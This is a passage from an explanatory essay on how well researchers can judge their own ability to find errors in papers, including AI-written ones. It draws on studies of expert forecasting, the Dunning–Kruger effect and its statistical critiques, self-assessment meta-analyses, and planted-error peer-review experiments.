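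Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics made the best forecasts. Behavioral economists did no better than economists in other fields. Academics who had published on the topic of a particular version, such as charitable giving, did not forecast it any better, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5 percent of the average error. The academics had not foreseen any of this, and expected the most-cited among them to do better and PhD students to do worse.

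Education did make a difference in wider comparisons. The academics' forecasts missed by 175 points on average, while online workers' forecasts missed by 272. Among the online workers, people with a college degree did better than people without one. But when DellaVigna and Pope judged forecasters only on how well they ranked the fifteen versions, undergraduates, business students and online workers did about as well as the academics, and PhD students did better. Whether the academics count as more expert than the online workers therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the scores themselves or only their order.

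A single scored forecast predicted how accurate academics' other forecasts would be, while their rank and citations did not. The scored forecast was for a version of the experiment that paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its result well from the results they had been given for 0, 1 and 10 cents. Academics whose forecast for this version was 100 points closer to the truth were also closer on the others, by an average of 9.6 points. That gain is modest, and the same forecast was about three times as informative about online workers.

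Most forecasters spent well under an hour on an artificial task, and DellaVigna and Pope think experts might have an advantage where institutional detail matters. Finding an error in a paper is also quite different from predicting how hard strangers will work, so a professor who forecasts key presses no better than her students may still catch many more faulty regressions.

Like the doctors in the earlier studies, these academics had already passed demanding selection. Height matters a great deal for who becomes a professional basketball player, but it is a poor guide to who will win a professional game, because everyone on the court is tall. Similarly, a doctorate in mathematics is good evidence that someone will find more errors in a proof than a person who never studied the subject, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two mathematicians will find more, or whether either will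 find most of the errors.

### Why practice often fails to produce skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that experience produces skilled intuition only under two conditions. The field must be regular enough that some observable signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those signs, which takes practice and good feedback. The two psychologists agreed on this despite having expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals who judge well under pressure.

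Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect dangerous infections before the blood tests come back positive. Sick infants show early signs, and a nurse who has seen enough cases can learn to recognize them. Stock traders have no such signs to learn, however long they work, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen. There may well be signs that a burning skyscraper with unusual structural damage will collapse, but the fire commander has never had the chance to learn them.

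Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and took their illness as confirmation of his diagnosis.

Even accurate feedback may not change how sure a person feels. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels no different from one that comes from an unreliable mental shortcut. They advise people to ask how regular the field is and how the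 person making the judgment learned its regularities.

### What a checker learns from her mistakes

Research papers often have patterns regular enough for a checker to learn. Many errors are visible in the text, such as group sizes that do not add up to the total or a definition of drug users that counts time before the first prescription, though some are not, like the hospital's unreported change of creatinine test. Someone who learned on papers written by people may find AI-written papers less regular, because the signs she knows may no longer be reliable, as seems to have happened with polished writing. New models also appear every few months, and the errors typical of one may be rare in the next.

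Poor feedback is probably the larger obstacle. When a referee points out an error, the author usually corrects the paper or explains why the referee is wrong. If a referee overlooks an error, the paper is published and she will probably never find out. Another team may find the mistake years later, if anyone does, but they are unlikely to tell her because most journals keep referees' names secret.

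A checker who counts only the missed flaws she hears about will therefore overestimate her detection rate. Suppose two checkers each read 100 papers, every one with a single flaw, and later learn of one in ten of the flaws they miss.

| | Checker who finds 80% | Checker who finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws she finds | 80 | 30 |
| Flaws she misses | 20 | 70 |
| Missed flaws she later hears about | 2 | 7 |
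| Her detection rate, judging by the flaws she knows of | 80/82 = 98% | 30/37 = 81% |

If *d* is her true detection rate and *c* is the share of her misses that she hears about, the rate she sees is

*d* / [*d* + (1 − *d*)*c*].

The weaker checker will believe that she finds about 80 percent of flaws, the same mistake as in the first worked example. More years of the same work would not correct it. After 1,000 flawed papers, her recorded rate would still be 81 percent, and she would be surer of it because it rested on more cases. If she learned of half of her misses, her recorded rate would be 46 percent, which is still too high but low enough for her to realize that she misses many flaws.

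False alarms can inflate a referee's record further. If she mistakes a sound step for an error and the journal rejects the paper, she may count the step as another flaw she caught. Her position is a little like the typhoid doctor's, except that the authors she harms can complain or publish elsewhere.

Feedback is much better for some kinds of checking than for others. A programmer who thinks she has found a bug can run the code and know within seconds. A mathematician who accepts a wrong step in a proof may learn of her mistake within the week if someone tries to formalize the argument and gets stuck there. But the same person may get good feedback on one part of her work and almost none on another, and her skill may be just as uneven. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Their example is auditors, who may judge firm figures such as accounts receivable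 well and signs of fraud much less well. So a researcher's twenty years of checking are better evidence of skill on the kinds of error where she regularly found out when she was wrong.

### Measuring performance directly

Because all these signs are weak, the psychologist Anders Ericsson proposed measuring what people can do. In his approach, researchers find tasks that capture the essence of the work in a field and give them to everyone under the same conditions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expert performance as reproducible as well as superior, so performing brilliantly once would not be enough to show expertise.

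The classic case is chess, where the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters could quickly identify the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often did not even consider them. A position from a real game makes a good test because choosing a move is what chess players do, it takes only minutes, and later analysis can usually show which move was best.

Kahneman and Klein report that Klein's branch of psychology most often identifies experts by asking their colleagues. The workshop results from Burgman and colleagues seem to make that a bad idea. But firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under another captain have watched both captains work. Colleagues who have seen which of a checker's objections held up may likewise judge her better than people who know only her career. Burgman and colleagues found much the same pattern whether or not the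 participants knew one another. This counts against the idea a little, although working alongside someone is different from seeing which of her answers were right.

In most fields, nobody has built a set of tasks to test how well people check research, partly because there is no answer key. A tester who uses a real paper doesn't know all the errors in it. Planted errors give only a partial key, because a reader may also correctly object to something else in the paper. Some researchers avoid this problem by using measures that need no right answers. Lee (2012) describes a theory that defines experts as people who tell different cases apart and do so consistently.

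Expertise in checking research is also hard to test directly because the checking takes so long. A chess player can work through dozens of positions in an afternoon, but reading one dense proof carefully can take days, so a test of manageable length will contain few errors. If a checker finds 6 of 10 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the range to 50 to 70 percent, but reading that much might take her weeks. Her score would also apply only to the kinds of error in the test, and people can learn the answers in advance once the papers and their errors have circulated.

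People may be more willing to take a test than one would expect. Of the 124 people who came to the six workshops, only one refused to let the organisers use their answers. Doctors already sit exams during their careers, although these test knowledge more than the ability to find errors. When Choudhry and colleagues wrote, the American Board of Internal Medicine required only doctors it had first certified in or after 1990 to be re-examined periodically. It exempted the doctors with the most years in practice, although the evidence gave the most reason to test their knowledge.

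## Studies of how well people judge their own ability

Hardly any field has a test of how well people check research, so researchers usually have to rely on their own estimate of how well they do it. Psychologists have compared people's estimates of their own ability with measured performance for decades, but mostly in schoolwork, sport, jobs and short puzzles. Their results apply to checking research only as far as it resembles those tasks.

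### The Dunning–Kruger experiments

The most famous of these studies is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In its first experiment, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their scores depended on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students also estimated their own ability to recognise what is funny as a percentile, with 50 being average and 99 the very top. Those who scored in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th.

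Since people can reasonably disagree about jokes, the two psychologists repeated the experiment with questions that have right answers. They used 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school entrance test, 20 questions on English grammar, and 10 card problems. In a card problem, a student sees four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other." The student then decides which cards to turn over to test the rule.

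| | Logic (45 students) | Grammar (84 students) | Card problems (140 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: actual percentile | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Bottom quarter: own estimate of their ability | 68 | 67 | 55 |
| Top quarter: actual percentile | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Top quarter: own estimate of their ability | 74 | 72 | 76 |

The low scorers misjudged their own scores as well as their rank, so their errors did not come only from misjudging their classmates. On the logic test, the bottom quarter averaged 9.6 correct answers out of 20 but estimated 14.2. The top quarter averaged 16.9 and estimated 14.0, so no one could have told from the estimates alone which group had done better.

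Kruger and Dunning's explanation resembles the argument in *Charmides*. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when she rereads her sentence, because noticing the mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. Kruger and Dunning expect this only where knowledge is most of the skill. A bad golfer may know a lot about golf, and he can see when his shot goes wrong. Checking research is more like grammar, since nothing visible happens when a checker overlooks an error.

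They tested the explanation in two ways, both closer to checking answers than the original tests were. Several weeks after the grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter graded five other students' answers. The top quarter's grades correlated with the real scores at 0.66, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. Over the five tests, the top quarter's grades were off by a total of 9.2 answers, and the bottom quarter's by 17.4. In this small group, people who were worse at grammar were also worse at checking other people's grammar.

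The students then looked at their own tests again. Those in the top quarter raised their estimates of their rank, apparently because they had assumed that others found the questions as easy as they did. Those in the bottom quarter did not lower their estimates, even though they had just read better work than their own. A checker who reads a more skilled colleague's review might similarly fail to see that it is better. The students saw only answers, so she has a better chance if the colleague explains the objections, as the adviser did in Nguyen's example.

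In the other test, students first did the card problems. Half of them, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 of the ten problems. Students in this group who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 among those who had not. The trained students' estimate of how many problems they had solved fell from 5.3 before the lesson to 1.0 afterwards, while the untrained students' estimate rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

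The lesson shows that people can discover their own mistakes, without being told the answers, once they learn the rule they were missing. The difference in how accurately untrained low scorers and high scorers marked their own work is weaker evidence that low scorers are especially blind to their mistakes. If two students each mark all ten of their answers as right, the one who solved more problems will have marked more accurately, even though both judged their work the same way. Ten minutes of teaching were enough because the problems all depend on one rule. Someone who misreads survival models when checking research might need to study statistics for a year, and would first have to suspect that they needed to.

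### The statistical objection

In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected that much the same pattern would appear even if low scorers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. When two measurements are imperfectly correlated, people with an extreme value on one tend to have a less extreme value on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it applies to self-ratings and test scores.

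Suppose that self-ratings and scores correlate at 0.3, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The best prediction of a person's self-rating is then

predicted self-rating = 0.3 × score.

People in the bottom quarter score 1.27 standard deviations below the mean on average, so they will rate themselves only 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.38 below it. People in the top quarter score 1.27 above the mean and will rate themselves only 0.38 above it. The bottom quarter therefore appear to rate themselves far too highly, and the top quarter appear too modest by the same amount, even though everyone in this example has equal insight.

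Kruger and Dunning considered regression to the mean, but argued that it should produce errors of equal size at both ends of the scale. In their data, the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. But people also tend to think they are better than their average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) reviews this as a separate phenomenon. If it raises everyone's self-rating by the same amount, it adds to the overestimates at the bottom and reduces the underestimates at the top.

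To calculate the combined effect, suppose that people on average rank themselves at the 66th percentile, as they did in the joke experiment, that their self-rankings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the correlation is again 0.3.

| | Average actual percentile | Predicted self-ranking | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 58 | +46 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 64 | +27 |
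| Third quarter | 62.5 | 68 | +5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 74 | −14 |

The calculation puts the bottom quarter's self-estimate at the 58th percentile, exactly where Kruger and Dunning's students placed themselves, and the bottom quarter's error is more than three times as large as the top quarter's. The match is partly luck, since the 20-point figure is a guess based on later studies. But the calculation shows that larger errors among low scorers don't prove that they have less insight into their own ability.

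Bad luck on the test exaggerates the pattern further. A student who guesses badly on 20 questions may land in the bottom quarter even though her ability is higher, which makes her self-rating look more inflated than it is. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, whose argument The Psychologist summarises, call this "double-dipping" because researchers use the same score to sort people into groups and to judge the accuracy of their self-ratings. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoids the problem by using a separate block of questions for each purpose. Luck can't explain much of the result for the card problems, though, because an average of 0.3 problems solved out of ten is too low to be mostly bad luck.

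Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested whether low scorers are worse at judging their own ability or only appear to be because of regression to the mean. If they are worse, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the trend line relating self-ratings to test scores, or that line should curve. Regression alone would not produce either pattern. The researchers gave 929 people a difficult test of abstract reasoning and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The scatter was about the same for low and high scorers, and the line was almost perfectly straight. The researchers conclude that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

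The result may depend on how the researchers converted the self-ratings. People marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers turned the boxes into IQ points in equal steps, so box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1 percent of people reach. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thinks someone who marks box 20 out of 25 more likely means she is smarter than about 80 percent of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion would exaggerate the errors of people who rated themselves highly and could hide larger errors among low scorers. However, Hiller did not reanalyse the data and concedes that he has not tested what people meant by the boxes.

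A much larger study supports Kruger and Dunning. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar test with 3,515 people online and the logic test with 3,543. They compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both, a person starts with an expectation about her ability, judges whether she got each question right, with an error rate ε, and combines the two using Bayes' theorem.

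In the simpler model, ε is the same for everyone. Low scorers still overestimate themselves, because someone who expects to do fairly well and has only unreliable evidence to the contrary should stay close to what she expected. In the second model, the error rate falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly).

The model fit the logic test results best with ε₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.15. According to that model, a person with no correct answers would do no better than a coin toss at judging whether each answer was right, and a person with a perfect score would still misjudge 35 percent of her answers. For grammar, the error rate fell from 45 percent at the lowest score to 35 percent at the highest. These rates depend on other quantities that Jansen and colleagues held fixed, so they are not direct measurements of how often people misjudge an answer.

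The second model, which lets the error rate depend on the score, fitted better on both tests, and with samples this large the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the second model reduced the squared error of the predictions by only about 1 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic. So low scorers probably have somewhat less insight into their answers, but this explains only a little of what people say about their scores.

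Low scorers still overrate themselves, often by a lot, mainly because everyone's self-ratings are optimistic and only loosely related to their skill. The popular version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent are the most confident, doesn't fit even the original data. In all three tests in the first table, people in the bottom quarter ranked their own ability lower than people in the top quarter ranked theirs. Because nearly everyone's self-estimates are poor, even a researcher with good reason to think herself competent can't trust her estimate of how many errors she catches.

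### How closely self-ratings follow ability

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, give the broadest estimate of how weakly people's self-ratings correlate with their performance. They collected 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgements, and found an average correlation of 0.29. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, reported 0.32.

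With a correlation of 0.3, a person's self-rating is a weak guide to their ability. If ratings and abilities both follow a bell curve, about 38 percent of the quarter of people who rate themselves highest are in the top quarter for ability, and about 35 percent are in the bottom half. A department that chose researchers to check AI-written papers because they rated themselves highly would do somewhat better than if it chose them at random.

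The correlation also doesn't measure how much checkers overestimate themselves as a group. If every checker overestimated the share of errors she finds by 40 percentage points, self-ratings and detection rates would correlate perfectly, but every checker would still be badly wrong about how much to trust a paper in which she found no errors.

Accuracy varied a good deal between kinds of ability.

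| Ability | Correlation between self-rating and performance |
|---|---|
| Language competence | 0.63 |
| Academic ability | 0.33 |
| Sports | 0.31 |
| Job skills | 0.26 |
| Medical skills | 0.22 |
| Memory | 0.15 |
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's behaviour | 0.09 |

Zell and Krizan attribute the extremes to differences in feedback. People who speak a foreign language badly find out all the time, because others fail to understand them. People who judge from someone's face whether he is lying rarely learn whether they were right. Referees are closer to the second group, because they seldom hear about the errors they missed.

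Other comparisons also suggest that checkers will find it hard to judge their own ability. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones, and checking a paper is complex. It was 0.28 when people rated a specific ability and 0.18 when they rated a broad one, so an epidemiologist may learn a little more from asking whether she would notice a misused survival model than whether she is a good epidemiologist. Zell and Krizan did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the one for complexity is based on only two meta-analyses.

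In four meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, people judged themselves hardly better after doing a task than before it. The correlation between their self-assessments and their performance was 0.29 afterwards and 0.27 beforehand. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinions of themselves affect how hard a task feels, so that someone who thinks she is good at it finds it easier than someone who does equally well but has a lower opinion of herself. A checker's feeling that she understood a paper may likewise come partly from the confidence she had before reading it.

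The correlation is low partly because of measurement error. In ten meta-analyses that reported the correlation both with and without a correction for this error, the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. The correlation could easily be lower than average among specialists, because they differ less from one another in ability than the students in many of these studies do. None of the 22 meta-analyses was about finding errors in research, so the correlation for that skill is unknown.

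Doctors are the best-studied profession here, and they need to know their weaknesses because they mostly choose their own continuing education. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, found 17 studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with an outside measure. Davis says in HealthDay's *Doctors Often Overestimate Their Expertise* that the doctors misjudged their competence in about two-thirds of the studies. In several studies, the least skilled and the most confident doctors were the least accurate. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, because the gap between score and self-rating should be largest for people who are extreme on either one.

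### Whether training improves self-knowledge

The students in the Dunning–Kruger experiments had no special training in logic or grammar, but an experiment with everyday objects suggests a reason to doubt that years of study make people better judges of what they know. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a full explanation of how each one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People had thought they understood the mechanism until they tried to describe it, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

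The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films. Someone who tries to recall a capital either produces a name or doesn't, but someone who can picture a zip's slider and teeth can easily mistake that picture for an understanding of why the teeth lock. Similarly, a reader who knows what a scientific method such as a survival model is for, what its output looks like and when people use it may feel that she knows how it works.

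Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, applied the same procedure to academic subjects. People with more education judged quite accurately how well they could explain topics they knew only from everyday life. But they overrated their ability to explain topics related to their own college major, and were surprised by how little they could explain when they tried. Fisher and Keil traced this mistake to forgetting in a third experiment. People remembered once understanding the subject but did not realise how much detail they had since lost.

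A college major requires much less expertise than research does, and a biologist who works on cell division every week is less likely to forget how it works. But the finding may well apply to the parts of a specialist's training that she no longer uses. An epidemiologist who passed a demanding course in survival analysis fifteen years ago could be more confident about judging the model in an AI-written paper than a colleague who never took one, with little more knowledge to justify that confidence. The experiment doesn't show that she would miss an error in the model, because people often recognise mistakes in things they could not have explained unaided.

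In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stavroula Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) tested whether people who feel knowledgeable claim to know things that don't exist. Participants rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and then of 15 financial terms, including three the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they said they were with the invented terms. The researchers found similar results for other topics, even when they warned people that some of the terms were not real.

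In a further experiment, taking an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed more knowledge of invented places than people who had taken a hard quiz or none. Feeling expert can therefore make people think they recognise made-up things, whatever they actually know. The participants were ordinary people with high opinions of themselves, and practising specialists might notice a fake term in their own field at once. But an AI-written paper may well cite a plausibly named theorem or statistical test that doesn't exist, and a reader who is sure of her knowledge may be less likely to look it up.

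In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested 118 American doctors on a task much like their own work. Each doctor diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 10. The doctors diagnosed 55 percent of the easier cases correctly and 6 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

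The doctors' accuracy fell by nine-tenths on the hard cases, so their confidence was almost useless for distinguishing cases they could solve from cases they could not. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who most needed help did not reliably seek it. However, the study used only two hard cases, and a doctor with a real patient could have waited to see how the illness developed. Nearly all the doctors also failed to solve the hard cases, whereas errors in research papers may seldom be that hard for the right specialist to find.

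Even people with good judgement can go wrong if they don't know what information they are missing. In *The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (2024), Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher described an imaginary school whose water supply was running out and asked 1,261 people whether it should merge with another school. Some people read the arguments on both sides, while others read only about half the information, most of it favouring one side. Those who read half felt about as well informed and as competent to decide as those who read everything. They also expected most other people to agree with them, although their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read.

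Those participants had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A checker knows that a paper's author has selected what to report, but she may still have no idea what the author left out, such as the change of creatinine test in the kidney study.

### Noticing doubt while working

In all these ratings, people sum themselves up or say how much they understand. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study the education of health professionals, argue that safe practice depends more on self-monitoring than on this kind of self-assessment. For example, a surgeon with a poor idea of how she ranks among surgeons may still monitor herself well enough to slow down when an operation stops looking familiar.

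*Exploring the Divergence Between Self-Assessment and Self-Monitoring* (2011) measured both in the same people. Participants estimated their ability, then worked through questions that they could either answer or put off. As in most earlier research, the estimates had little to do with performance. But three measures taken on individual questions were strongly related to whether participants could answer correctly: whether they chose to answer, how long they took to decide, and how confident they were in the answers they gave.

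Part of the difference is that in self-assessment, a person has to rank herself against others whose work she has mostly not seen, while in self-monitoring she only has to sort her own questions. Those questions may range from very easy to impossible, so it would be surprising if people could not tell them apart at all. Still, someone checking research often needs only to sort questions in this way. She can look up a formula, or ask a statistician about one paragraph, without knowing how she ranks among epidemiologists, provided she notices that she is unsure.

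People seem to judge their own knowledge best when not knowing feels different from knowing. Someone who can't recall an answer notices the blank or the delay. It is harder when a wrong answer comes to mind as readily as a right one, because there is no hesitation to notice. The doctors in Meyer's experiment could easily think of a diagnosis, but it was usually wrong. The students who solved almost none of the card problems similarly used a rule that seemed to work.

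A checker will meet both situations in one paper. The epidemiologist feels lost as soon as she opens the code, but nothing in the creatinine results makes her hesitate. Eva and Regehr's participants were given a question each time they had to decide whether they knew the answer. A reader gets no such prompt for an error she has never thought to look for. An AI system that writes equally smoothly about everything may give her fewer reasons to pause, and using such a system can also change how people judge their own ability.

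## Experiments on how many errors specialist reviewers find

In the 1990s, editors of medical journals began planting errors in papers and sending the papers to their own reviewers. People wrote and reviewed these papers without AI, so the results are a baseline for how well specialists check ordinary research.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In these experiments, the researchers compared each reviewer's report with the list of planted errors, so an error that a reviewer noticed but did not mention counted as missed.

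Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who returned reports mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Smith (1997), the BMJ's editor, adds in his editorial *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16 percent found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

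In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript about a trial of a migraine treatment and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors. About two-thirds did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

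In the largest experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Not everyone reviewed all three.

| Experiment | Major errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
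| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The averages are similar, but individual reviewers differed a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first of the three BMJ papers. If every reviewer had the same 29 percent chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.4. The extra variation suggests that individual detection rates had a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points. A reviewer one standard deviation below the average would then find about 13 percent of such errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation above it about 44 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that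 finding one error doesn't make a reviewer more likely to find the next. With this much variation, a specialist can't assume that her own rate is close to the average of about 30 percent.

A referee's record of correctly rejecting terrible papers is poor evidence that she would catch the one serious mistake in a good paper, though it may lead her to believe she would. All three BMJ papers deserved rejection, and most reviewers recommended it while missing about two-thirds of the major errors. A reviewer with a 30 percent chance of finding each error will find at least one of nine 96 percent of the time, but if a paper has only one error, she will miss it 70 percent of the time.

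The reviewers who missed more errors were also more lenient. Reviewers of all three papers most often caught biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning people to groups in a trial. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40 percent of the other reviewers.

### What training changed

The BMJ experiment tested whether training helps reviewers (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and a third group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

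| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find nearly one more error in the second paper. The advantage was smaller on the third paper, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. Some advantage may have remained, however. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports an average of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, a difference of 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures appear to come from the same third paper, with the two trained groups combined. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has low confidence in this result. Even if the gain lasted, the trained reviewers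 missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

Of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion, 81 percent of the workshop group and 82 percent of the home-study group thought their reviews would improve. Editors who didn't know which reviewers had trained scored the next reviews from 1 to 5. On average, the workshop group scored 0.16 points higher than the untrained group, and the home-study group scored 0.29 points higher. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. Someone who has just taken a course on spotting statistical errors has some reason to think she has improved, but her feeling that she has is weak evidence of how much.

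Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92 percent of the home-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the untrained reviewers. This was an improvement because the paper deserved rejection. But the trial included no sound paper, so it can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad or just more willing to reject.

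A day of training is very little compared with a degree in statistics. To study whether longer training or experience makes people better reviewers, researchers have had to compare people who already differ in how much they have.

### Whether a reviewer's background predicts her reviews

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007) made that comparison at the emergency-medicine journal that Baxt and colleagues had studied. Callaham and Tercier surveyed 306 reviewers about their careers and collected their 2,856 reviews from a four-year period. An editor had scored each review from 1 to 5.

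Academic rank, formal training in appraising research and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. A degree in statistics or epidemiology made no significant difference either. After the researchers controlled for the other characteristics, only working in a university hospital predicted both whether a review was acceptable and whether it was excellent rather than satisfactory. Without those controls, reviewers who had finished their training within the last ten years did somewhat better than their seniors, which fits the studies of doctors' years in practice.

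Together, the reviewers' background characteristics barely predicted whether a review would be acceptable. An editor who used the statistical model to guess which of two reviews was acceptable and which was not would be right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Some of this may be due to selection. The journal had stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and only 7 percent of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory, so there were few poor reviews to predict. The editors' scores are also an imperfect measure of how well reviewers find errors. An editor can see whether a review is thorough, fair and well argued, but she can't tell which errors the reviewer missed unless she has found them herself.

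Callaham and Tercier summarise an earlier study at the BMJ that is slightly more favourable to formal training. Reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, as did those under 40, but together training and age accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in quality. A department that assigns an AI-written clinical study to a statistician under 40 is probably choosing sensibly, but it still won't know whether she finds 15 percent of the errors or 45 percent.

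### Mathematicians who disagree about a short proof

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested whether mathematicians agree about a proof by asking 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. Agreement might seem more likely on a short, elementary proof than in medicine, where researchers can argue about whether a weakness in a trial is serious.

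The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument an objection from other mathematicians, most did not change their minds.

The mathematicians who accepted the argument seem to have thought it was good enough without the missing justification. If they had merely overlooked the gap, many of them should have changed their minds once they saw it. This complicates the view that a checker can usually recognise an error once somebody points it out, because she also has to agree that it is an error. It also complicates detection rates, because a mathematician who accepted this argument would be marked wrong only if the people who wrote the test had rejected it.

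The experiment used only one argument, so it is weak evidence of how often mathematicians disagree in general. Specialists in a narrow research area may share stricter standards than a mixed group looking at a calculus exercise. A formal proof removes this kind of disagreement, though people still have to judge whether the statement it proves is the one they wanted.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

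Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, so researchers often measure whether reviewers agree with each other instead. The largest such experiment took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, which did not know about the duplication (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

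Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came in, both committees accepted 99 and exactly one committee accepted 203. Both rejected the other 580, or the authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees therefore disagreed on 23 percent of papers. If each had accepted papers by lottery at the same average rate, 22.7 percent, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent.

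One committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller version of the experiment, run in 2014 with 166 papers, gave nearly the same results.

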